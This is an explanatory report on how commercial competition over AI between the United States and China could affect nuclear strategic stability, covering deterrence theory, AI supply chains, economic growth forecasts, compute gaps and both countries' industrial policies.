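# Economic competition over AI between nuclear-armed states and its effect on strategic stability

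## Strategic stability and the states competing over AI

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to expand its arsenal quickly. American and Soviet strategists developed the idea during the Cold War, when the two superpowers traded little with each other and competed mainly in weapons. Much of the competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI), by contrast, is commercial. Companies and governments want the best chips, the largest data centres and the economic growth that AI may bring, and each country still buys things it needs from the other. Scholars disagree about whether this competition can make nuclear war or a nuclear arms race more likely, and about how it might do so.

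### What the term means

Governments often use the term "strategic stability" without defining it. Edward Warner, who represented the US Secretary of Defense in the talks on New START (the treaty that limited US and Russian strategic weapons until February 2026), distinguished three uses, and *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton 2013) starts from his list. In the narrowest use, the term means that states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up their nuclear forces. More broadly, it means the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states. Most broadly, it means peaceful and harmonious relations across a region or the whole world.

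The narrow meaning has the strongest basis in diplomacy. In June 1990 Washington and Moscow issued a joint statement that defined strategic stability as the lack of incentives to conduct a nuclear strike, but did not commit them to avoiding every conflict (Troitskiy 2021). Acton narrows the term further, counting a relationship as unstable only if one side has, or thinks it has, a reason to change its nuclear forces out of fear that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. The difference matters when judging the effects of economic competition. Suppose AI makes a state so rich that it doubles its arsenal for prestige. That is already instability under Warner's narrow definition, but under Acton's it becomes instability only once the rival starts to fear nuclear first use.

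The broad meaning became official in May 2026, when President Trump visited Beijing and President Xi announced that the two had agreed on a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Xi explained this as cooperation first, competition within proper limits, manageable differences and a peace that both sides can expect to last, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He did not mention nuclear forces. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) repeated the phrase but was mostly about trade, including an order for 200 Boeing aircraft and two new boards to manage trade and investment. Davenport (2026) judges in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* that the Chinese wording concerns politics and economics as much as the military balance. Trump told reporters that he had raised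 "denuclearization" and received a very positive response, but China's foreign minister did not mention arms control in his statement.

Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, thinks the two governments meant different things even by the broad version, with Washington wanting economic calm and Beijing wanting American caution over Taiwan. She also points out that the new trade board deals only with "non-sensitive goods", which seems to leave out advanced chips, AI and export controls. So the stability the two presidents proclaimed does not obviously extend to their economic rivalry over AI, or to their nuclear weapons. Relations can warm while one side's missiles become easier to destroy. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter enemies for decades, yet neither could safely attack the other. Whether AI rivalry raises the risk of nuclear war is a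 question about the narrow meaning, which has several components.

### Second strikes, crises and arms races

Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that deterrence depends on a state's ability to strike back after suffering an attack, so the number of weapons it owns in peacetime reveals little about its ability to deter. Many Western writers in the 1950s assumed instead that two nuclear arsenals cancelled each other out. The journalist Richard Rovere had claimed that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would make aggression a folly even for an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter put the chance that one of those bombers would survive the attack at about one in a million, even if the ten were kept at separate sites in extremely strong shelters.

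A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and be available to retaliate. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles it must clear. Its owner must be able to run it in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents. It must survive the attack. Someone must then decide to retaliate and get the order through. The weapons must reach enemy territory, penetrate the defences there and destroy their targets despite shelters and evacuation. The attacker can work on whichever hurdle the force looks least able to clear. The list is still useful for sorting claims about AI and nuclear weapons, because most of them concern a single hurdle. Better sensors would threaten survival, cyberattacks would threaten the order to retaliate, and better interceptors would threaten penetration.

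A state whose force cannot clear the hurdles is vulnerable to a disarming first strike, which aims to destroy its nuclear weapons before it can use them. RAND's 1954 study *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* called a vulnerable Strategic Air Command, then the American bomber force, "an urgent invitation". Missiles on submarines offered a solution, and in the late 1950s, according to Acton, American planners began to add options for retaliation to war plans that had relied heavily on striking first.

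When two rivals both have second-strike forces, each can destroy the other's cities whatever the other does. Many strategists came to regard this mutual vulnerability as the safest arrangement available. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review* (2026), they reasoned that no leader could rationally start a nuclear war, or even risk one, if the victim could always answer with unbearable damage. A missile shield too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles the victim had left after a first strike, so a shield can make striking first more attractive. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the two superpowers accepted limits on their shields. The preamble, quoted in *Russia in Global Affairs*, listed a slower race in offensive weapons and a lower risk of nuclear war as the expected benefits.

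Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability that concerns the incentive to strike first during a confrontation. In the classic account, given by the economist Thomas Schelling in 1960, two states in a severe crisis each believe that whoever fires first will suffer less. Neither wants war, but each has a reason to fire sooner because it knows the other might fire out of fear. Acton's examples include 18 October 1969, during the border conflict between China and the Soviet Union, when the Chinese defence minister Lin Biao put his country's nuclear forces on alert because he thought a Soviet nuclear attack was imminent. Such an alert makes weapons harder to destroy, but it can also look like preparation for an attack, and moving weapons raises the chance of an accidental or unauthorised launch. Acton thinks that if fear did lead to nuclear use, a few shots meant to scare the opponent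 into backing down would be much more likely than a massive strike on its arsenal.

Arms-race stability concerns the incentive to build more or better weapons in peacetime. Until 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had been content with a small force of long-range nuclear weapons. Early that year he learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis the previous summer. Partly for that reason, in Acton's account, he sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba as a quick remedy and approved a large build-up of long-range forces as a slower one. Acton treats crisis instability and arms-race instability as one phenomenon on two timescales because the same fear of being struck first drives both.

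Khrushchev's quick remedy of placing nuclear missiles in Cuba led to the Cuban Missile Crisis, which left nobody safer while it lasted. The crisis illustrates the security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond. The measures need not be military. In the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), its director, Karim Haggag, describes a cycle in which the great powers' efforts to protect their security and dominance deepen the general sense of insecurity. He says states increasingly use trade, technology and supply chains, among other things, as weapons.

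Critics have long found this way of thinking too mechanical. They argue that wars begin over politics and that the details of missile silos are secondary. One critic, Frank Harvey, wrote that economic ties predicted US-Russian relations far better than military competition did, and that large-scale conflict between the two countries was increasingly remote. The war in Ukraine and Western sanctions have since weakened his example. Acton accepts the critics' general point but offers a modest defence of the concept, arguing that if relations become severely strained for any reason, it is better that nobody feels pushed to fire first.

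*Strategic Stability and Its Limits* raises a different objection, that states do not always want stability. The United States had promised to defend West Berlin against much larger conventional forces, so it needed Soviet leaders to believe that a local war might turn nuclear. In 1961 Schelling, the theorist of stability, advised President Kennedy on how to use nuclear weapons for bargaining in such a war. Governments with distant allies to protect will have the same incentive today to make rivals fear nuclear escalation.

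On the account in Acton's reply to his critics, economic rivalry over AI could do harm in two ways. It could create strain by making the United States and China more hostile or more frightened, or it could change their forces by funding weapons that threaten the other side's deterrent.

### Who builds AI, and who depends on whom

AI depends on a long industrial supply chain. Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025), economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), divide it into five layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models (large models on which others build products) and applications. For questions of war and peace, it helps to split the hardware layer into chip design and chip manufacturing, because the firms that design the chips mostly do not make them.

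American firms dominate the design of AI chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that Nvidia's chips account for over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, and the Chinese company Huawei has a small but growing share. Manufacturing is far more concentrated. One company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip at its plants in Taiwan, though its American expansion began operating in 2025.

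The finished chips go into data centres. Stanford HAI put the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about what New York State uses at its peak. The United States has more than ten times as many data centres of all kinds as any other country. Developers train models by running enormous amounts of data through the chips, sometimes for more than 100 days at a stretch. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Most of the wealth and military value appears only when companies, armies and ministries use models.

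A state that controls an early layer of the AI supply chain can withhold inputs from everyone further down, but no state controls every layer. *The geography of AI firms* (Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) traced 1,246 AI-producing firms in 32 economies and found that China and the United States were the biggest markets for AI production, while most economies specialised in only a few layers.

SIPRI counts nine states with nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of these, only the United States and China are home to any of the world's largest AI firms listed in BIS's *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (2026). The other firms on that list are based in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, none of which has nuclear weapons.

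Counts of models show the same pattern. Stanford HAI credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30, and Britain and France with one each. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", so these figures overstate how many frontier models each country made. The chart lists no model from Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea or Israel, but it covers only selected places, so their absence doesn't prove that they made none.

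The United States builds frontier models and designs the chips for them but relies on Taiwan to make most of those chips. China builds models close to the frontier, and its own chip industry supplies a small part of the world's compute. Britain and France have some model developers but depend on foreign hardware. On this evidence, the other five nuclear-armed states depend on other countries for both leading models and leading chips, whatever they produce at home.

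Russia and the United States hold most of the world's nuclear warheads, but Russia plays little part in the AI economy. It could come to fear that American AI might weaken its nuclear deterrent, and it has no comparable industry to respond with.

### Five races, and the question of a finish line

Much of the talk about competition concerns two kinds of AI that may not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive work. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains a different definition from each contributor, but most describe a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at least as well as a person, with some autonomy. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work. Since September 2026 the US government has also used that word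 for AI in general, so an official statement about superintelligence may refer to ordinary software.

"The AI race" usually means the race to AGI. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (July 2025), count at least five races between the United States and China:

- The race to innovate has AGI as its prize. Kahl and Mitre gave American companies a fragile lead, with the best Chinese models only months behind.
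- The race to bring AI into armed forces and intelligence services depends on how fast a government can adopt what companies invent. They saw an advantage for China, where the state requires civil and military industry to work together.
- The race to use AI throughout the economy is about productivity. American companies excel in software, but China installs more industrial robots than any other country and has factories that run around the clock without workers.
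- The race to build the global "tech stack" is about whose chips, data centres and standards other countries use. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that winning meant 80 percent of the world on American technology.
- The race to the bottom is one that both countries ought to avoid. Each is tempted to skimp on safety in order to keep up with the other.

These races are only loosely connected, so a country can lead in one and trail in another. American firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10 percent, according to an estimate in Kahl's later article for Foreign Affairs, yet the gap between their best models was a matter of months. Only the military race affects nuclear forces directly. The others affect them more slowly, by changing what each state can afford and what it fears.

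It also matters whether any of the races has an end. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 likened the contest to the space race, which the United States "won". Writers for Lawfare object that the space race ended with a Moon landing and that AI has no comparable endpoint. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026) makes a related point about Kahl and Mitre's five contests. It argues that even the first country to reach AGI would only then begin to collect the benefits, which would take years and be offset by the harm from every accident along the way. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) found that scholars mostly avoid calling the competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology. They do accept that it may include an arms race in military AI.

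Whether governments believe the AI race has a finish line matters for nuclear stability. A government that believes in one sees a deadline after which nothing it does will help, while one that expects the benefits to build up gradually has time to catch up, copy or bargain.

### From economic rivalry to nuclear danger

James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even AGI would end mutual vulnerability, because no state could test a disarming strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, answers that leaders act on what they believe. If they think a rival will soon be able to disarm them, they may attack first even if the rival could never do so. Both could be right, so assessing each of the following routes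 requires evidence about perceptions as well as technology.

1. Industrial policy, which is government action to build up chosen industries, ties AI companies to national power. A rival may read commercial investment as military preparation and answer in kind.
2. Pressure to stay ahead leads developers to cut safety work. The failure or misuse of a powerful system could then start a crisis or worsen one.
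3. Export controls, laws that forbid certain sales abroad or require a licence for them, meet with retaliation, for instance over rare earths. Trade becomes a means of coercion, and the state under pressure may take greater risks.
4. Dependence on Taiwan's chip factories raises the stakes in the dispute that Xi calls the most important issue between China and the United States.
5. A state that expects to be weaker later may start a preventive war now. Its rising rival cannot easily calm it, because no promise of restraint binds a state once it has grown strong. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.
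6. Wealth and technology from AI could produce weapons and sensors that threaten a second-strike force. The threatened state then has reason to build more weapons in peacetime and to fire earlier in a crisis.
7. A state that fears a rival's AI project may sabotage it, and an attack on a data centre or its power supply could escalate into a war between nuclear powers.

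## How large an economic lead AI could give

Most of the ways economic rivalry could lead to nuclear danger become more plausible the larger the gap between the rivals and the faster it grows. A government that expects its country to be a tenth poorer than its rival in 2050 has little reason to gamble now, but it might see more reason if it expected the rival to produce ten times as much within a decade. Economists have published forecasts consistent with either outcome.

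### Growth forecasts and what divides them

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects AI to raise total output by about one percent over ten years. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which reviews this literature, explains that he combined evidence on which tasks AI can affect with estimates of the cost savings.

Estimates of AI's effect on productivity depend heavily on their assumptions. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's framework but replaces his average productivity gain of 27 percent, which came from early studies of call centres and writing tasks. It uses 175.1 percent, projected from experiments with newer models on consulting, data analysis and management work. Multiplying that by the 19.9 percent of tasks that AI can automate and by labour's 57 percent share of costs gives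 a productivity rise of about 20 percent over the decade. Part of the difference from Acemoglu's estimate comes from omitting his assumption that firms would find it profitable to automate only 23 percent of the exposed tasks within ten years. Restoring that assumption reduces the rise to less than 5 percent.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the wide differences between forecasts mainly to AI researchers anticipating AGI while most economists do not. A large survey suggests that this explanation is incomplete. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 69 economists and 52 AI experts gave forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026. The two groups saw almost the same chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 (61 percent for the economists, 62 percent for the AI experts), yet the economists still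 expected the US economy to grow at about 2.5 percent a year.

The researchers also asked about a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots did nearly all factory work faster than people. The median economist forecast growth of only 3.5 percent in 2050 in that scenario, with an 80 percent range from 1 to 7. AI experts forecast 5.3 percent, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. So much of the dispute is about how extremely capable AI would affect an economy once it existed.

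One view is that the tasks hardest to automate would limit the economic gains from AI. Suppose a product needs two stages of work in sequence, each taking a week. If AI makes the first stage instantaneous, output doubles, but it can't rise further unless the second stage also speeds up. The economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti call hard-to-automate tasks "weak links". Their model puts output 4 percent above its normal path by 2040 and 19 percent above it by 2060, according to the blog post *Impact of AI on science*.

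Economists who take explosive growth seriously assume that automation eventually reaches the weak links too. A country today can't quickly turn extra income into extra workers. It could if machines were able to do essentially all work, including making more machines, and the new machines would then produce income to make still more. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not. New ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. In the model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), growth explodes if two feedback loops together outweigh that effect. The loops are discoveries in one field helping research in others, and higher output paying for more research. In their simulation, complete automation of software research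 plus 5 percent automation elsewhere was enough to produce a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years.

That simulation depends on how much research can be done in parallel. Ten thousand automated researchers would produce much less than ten thousand times the output of one if each experiment has to wait for the last. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises this objection to the standard models, though it still concludes that a technological explosion is probable. No developed economy has sustained double-digit growth, which supports the low forecasts. But this is weak evidence about what would happen if machines replaced nearly all labour, because no machines have ever been able to do so.

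### From growth rates to gaps

If two economies start equal and grow at different annual rates, the ratio of the larger to the smaller after *n* years is ((1 + faster rate) ÷ (1 + slower rate))ⁿ. If one grows at 10 percent and the other at 3 percent, the first will be (1.10 ÷ 1.03)¹⁰, or about 1.9, times as large as the second after ten years.

| Leader's growth per year | Rival's growth per year | Leader's size relative to rival after ten years |
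|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 2.5% | 1.10 |
| 10% | 3% | 1.93 |
| 30% | 3% | 10.3 |

In the first row, the leader grows at the surveyed economists' rate for rapid progress and its rival at the rate in their ordinary forecast, as if only the leader benefited from AI. Acemoglu's one percent would give a ratio of just 1.01.

The table assumes that the rival's growth never speeds up, which is unlikely for a country with its own AI industry. If the rival also reaches 30 percent growth, but three years after the leader, and grows at 5 percent until then, the ratio of the leader's economy to the rival's is (1.30 ÷ 1.05)³, again about 1.9. The ratio then stays at 1.9 because both economies grow at the same rate. A delay of nine months would leave the leader only 17 percent larger. If the leader's economy doubled every year, a nine-month delay would produce a ratio of 1.6, and a three-year delay a ratio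 of 6.9.

In 2000, when both countries had nuclear weapons, the American economy was more than eight times the size of China's at market exchange rates. Both have therefore already experienced a gap larger than a factor of two. A gap caused by AI would open faster than before, and China would be falling behind instead of catching up.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

If growth rates are constant, a country that starts late stops losing ground once it matches the leader's rate. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) describes a case in which it keeps losing ground. If AGI lets countries turn output into more labour, growth may speed up as an economy gets larger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. Under this equation,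 an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate, so an early lead keeps expanding until the leader produces almost everything. The leader would gain this dominance without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

Davidson says he holds his conclusions lightly. They assume that growth will accelerate, a premise he admits most economists reject. They also assume that the leader has more than half of world output, because countries that trade with each other grow as one economy. A leader with 25 percent, roughly the American share, would lose to the other 75 percent if they formed a bloc.

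Davidson thinks the United States could reach about 70 percent of world output. He bases this on Britain, whose share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The American share cannot itself rise eightfold, because it is already 25 percent, but his figure makes sense if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American to foreign output, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3. Britain's rise, however, took generations and began from a tiny share.

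A bare majority of world output would also give little advantage for a long time. Under Davidson's equation, a bloc with 51 percent would have to grow its economy about 220-fold before it produced ten times as much as the rest of the world. A bloc starting at 70 percent would have to grow only about sevenfold. The argument is therefore much stronger for a country or alliance that already dominates than for one that is slightly ahead.

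The third premise is that the leader could withstand cutting itself off from trade. No country can make advanced chips alone, and Davidson supposes for illustration that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. He thinks a leader might accept that loss, or withdraw gradually, if its economy was growing fast enough to recover within months.

Davidson finds it hard to answer the objection that countries behind the frontier can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. The leader's own companies would help them. He imagines American AI systems teaching German workers to build robots in German factories, because that is where the workers and machines are. Most of the new industry might then grow up outside the United States. The US government could ban companies from selling these AI services abroad,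 but that would make Americans poorer and hand customers to Chinese firms. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks an alliance is most likely to manage this, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

One reader, commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, argues that secrets would become easier to keep once AI systems replace human researchers, because no human would know the sensitive details and foreign intelligence services would have nobody to recruit. That may be true of laboratories, but it wouldn't protect the secrets of Davidson's German factories, because customers can take the products apart.

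Davidson deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. That is a large omission when the rivals have nuclear weapons, so his argument shows at most what would be economically possible.

### Invention and adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied three industrial revolutions in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) and found that wide adoption of new technology across the economy mattered more than invention. His finding contradicts a common theory that a country rises by dominating new industries first and collecting the profits. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals and in much of the underlying science, but the United States became the leading economy because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries and trained large numbers of ordinary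 engineers to use them. In the 1980s many observers expected Japan to overtake the United States because of its electronics industry, but American firms adopted computers more widely, and Japan fell back.

On Ding's account, a country could build the first AGI and still lose the economic contest to one that used slightly worse systems in more places, and any shift of power would take decades. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave similar reasons for their low forecasts, pointing to the long delays before electricity, cars and personal computers raised productivity. A government that expected AI to follow this pattern would not expect any single milestone to decide the contest.

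Three cases are a small sample, and in all of them people had to learn to use the new machines. An AI system that could do an office worker's entire job might spread faster, because firms could assign it work much as they would a new employee. But factories, power plants and regulators would still cause delays. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

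### The United States and China in late 2026

The American lead is widest in compute. Parrack (2026) puts it at about nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, while Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Estimates vary partly because Chinese companies use chips that are hard to count. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) cites estimates that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's computing power and chips rented abroad provide a quarter.

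American export controls account for part of the gap, and their enforcement could change it a great deal. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. If the US government lets those firms rent American chips through large US cloud companies, the ratio peaks at seven in 2027 and falls to five or three by 2030. With strict enforcement, it reaches twelve in 2027 and is anywhere from five to seventeen by 2030, depending mainly on how many chips China makes.

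Investment is similarly lopsided. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that the biggest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters this year, about 2 percent of US output. It puts worldwide data-centre spending at almost $1 trillion, which leaves roughly $330 billion for everyone else, including China.

The gap in models is much smaller. Wang gives American laboratories a lead of six to nine months. Under the constant-growth arithmetic above, that delay would leave a small economic gap even at 30 percent growth. It could matter far more if AI systems soon built their own successors without human help. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls think such a step could turn a small lead into a decisive one, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects gradual progress.

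The figures on business use of AI are the least satisfactory, because they make it hardest to say whether the US or China leads. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. *The China syndrome* claims that American businesses are adopting AI more slowly than Chinese ones. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, uses an American survey to argue that China is strong in robots and manufacturing. But in earlier work, Ding found that China was worse at spreading new technologies through its economy than at inventing them. If he is right about what decides shifts of power, business use is the measure that matters most.

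### What narrows a lead

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable chips can run it. Many of the best are Chinese, and American companies use them. A November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two House committees, covered by The Record in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The companies it describes choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good enough.

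American data centres also sell access to Chinese models. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026) note in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that at least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offer the latest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They worry that American chips are helping Chinese developers win customers. But American firms also benefit from Chinese research at little cost. Where companies in both countries can run the same good model, owning a somewhat better one gives a smaller economic advantage.

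Copying can also narrow a lead. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a rival's model and trains its own on the answers. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, credits distillation, along with smuggled and rented chips, with keeping Chinese companies only three to six months behind. After the US government and American laboratories acted against all three in November 2026, he put the gap at nine months. If he is right, China had stayed close partly through access to American technology, and a determined leader can somewhat slow the spread of its technology.

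Espionage could quickly erase an economic lead in AI. A trained model is a computer file, so a thief who copies it gets the result of the whole training effort. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can close most of it overnight by theft or copying, and says the leading laboratories are not on course to secure themselves against a foreign state.

Better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in AI capabilities, according to Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, though the newest models may have used more, according to a reply there.

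That is a modest amount of computing for a large company. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and training typically achieves around 40 percent of that. Thirty thousand H100s would finish the job in a little over three months. *The China syndrome* cites an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. A Chinese company that learned the right methods could train a comparable model with far less than American levels of compute.

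Discovering the methods, however, requires chips for experiments, and Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese competitor might do research about 1.9 times as fast. Compute also limits how many copies of a finished model a country can run. Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research and one American laboratory matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left as China for putting AI to work. Even if a country can close a gap in models overnight through theft, it needs years of manufacturing to close a gap in chips.

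## Industrial policy and the race for AI leadership

Chip factories and power plants take years to build, and private investors may build them in another country or not at all. Governments therefore have ordinary economic reasons to subsidise them. American leaders have also defended subsidies as a way to beat China, and Chinese leaders have defended theirs as a way to stop depending on the United States.

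### American support

The largest American subsidies predate the current enthusiasm for AI. President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022, before ChatGPT was released. It provided $52.7 billion for the semiconductor industry, including $39 billion for building or expanding factories in the United States, partly to reduce reliance on Taiwan. Companies could also claim a tax credit for 25 percent of their investment in chip plants, and Congress raised the rate to 35 percent in July 2025.

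In August 2025 the Trump administration began to take stakes in companies in return for subsidies, acquiring about 10 percent of Intel, a struggling American chipmaker, for $8.9 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion was grant money that the government had promised Intel under the CHIPS Act but not yet paid. The other $3.2 billion came from a programme to make secure chips for the armed forces.

The federal government has supported data centres mostly by offering land, permits and electricity. Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* lists three presidential orders on nuclear reactors from 23 May 2025 and one on faster permits for data centres from 23 July. One of the reactor orders directed the Department of Energy to start designating AI data centres at its sites as "critical defense facilities". The department then chose four sites for private AI data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee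 and Savannah River in South Carolina, where other plants process uranium and tritium for nuclear warheads.

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* on the same day as the permit order. The plan gave federal agencies more than 90 tasks, including loosening rules on AI companies, but no budget. Its introduction describes "a race to achieve global dominance". According to Asia Times, the plan predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. In a preamble that Computer Weekly quoted, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative.

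In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Scientific American noted that he set no budget and that federal agencies were making massive cuts to research grants at the time. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that by July 2026 federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to the mission and selected 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. In October the department announced another $159 million (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). Some of this money may come from existing research funds. *Genesis Mission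 Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes reports that the office of Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, is diverting research funds to it, which Gil disputes.

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI and gives Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). It followed a White House summit at which technology executives signed a separate accord (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The signatures Trump posted online included those of leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

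The new name could mislead foreign governments. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) is about 18 research awards, but a foreign official could read the headline as news of a crash programme. No evidence has emerged that anyone has made this mistake, and Chinese specialists on American policy presumably know about the order.

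### Chinese support

China's government has been buying shares in chip companies for much longer. It set up a national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and added a second fund of about 204 billion in 2019. The third, from May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion), slightly more than the first two combined. A separate fund for AI companies followed in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion).

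China's State Council published the "AI Plus" programme in August 2025 to promote the use of AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. Its main targets are adoption rates for AI agents and smart devices of above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030, though it is vague about how officials should measure them.

AI Plus is also part of the 15th five-year plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. In its October 2025 proposals for the plan, the Communist Party's leadership called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and several other technologies. China's legislature approved the plan in March 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips.

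Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, summed up China's AI strategy in June 2026 by saying that the country's greatest advantage lay in its many factories, industries and cost-conscious business owners, and "was never about building the largest model" (Asia Times, 2026). At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). A year earlier, Trump had ordered his officials to promote exports of complete packages of American AI technology.

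### How subsidies come to look hostile

The purpose of a data centre is harder to identify than that of a tank factory. The same centre can train a customer-service chatbot one month and software for finding submarines the next, and it looks the same in a satellite photograph. Military planners have to guess how a rival intends to use its data centres, so they pay attention to what its leaders say.

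Public statements by Trump and his officials give Chinese officials reason to connect America's commercial AI programme with its military one. In a December 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump wrote that American leadership in AI would promote "dominance across many domains". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), which covers AI in the armed forces and intelligence services, lists the civilian Action Plan among the steps towards "American AI dominance". American officials have similar grounds for suspicion, since the Chinese state requires civil and military industry to work together.

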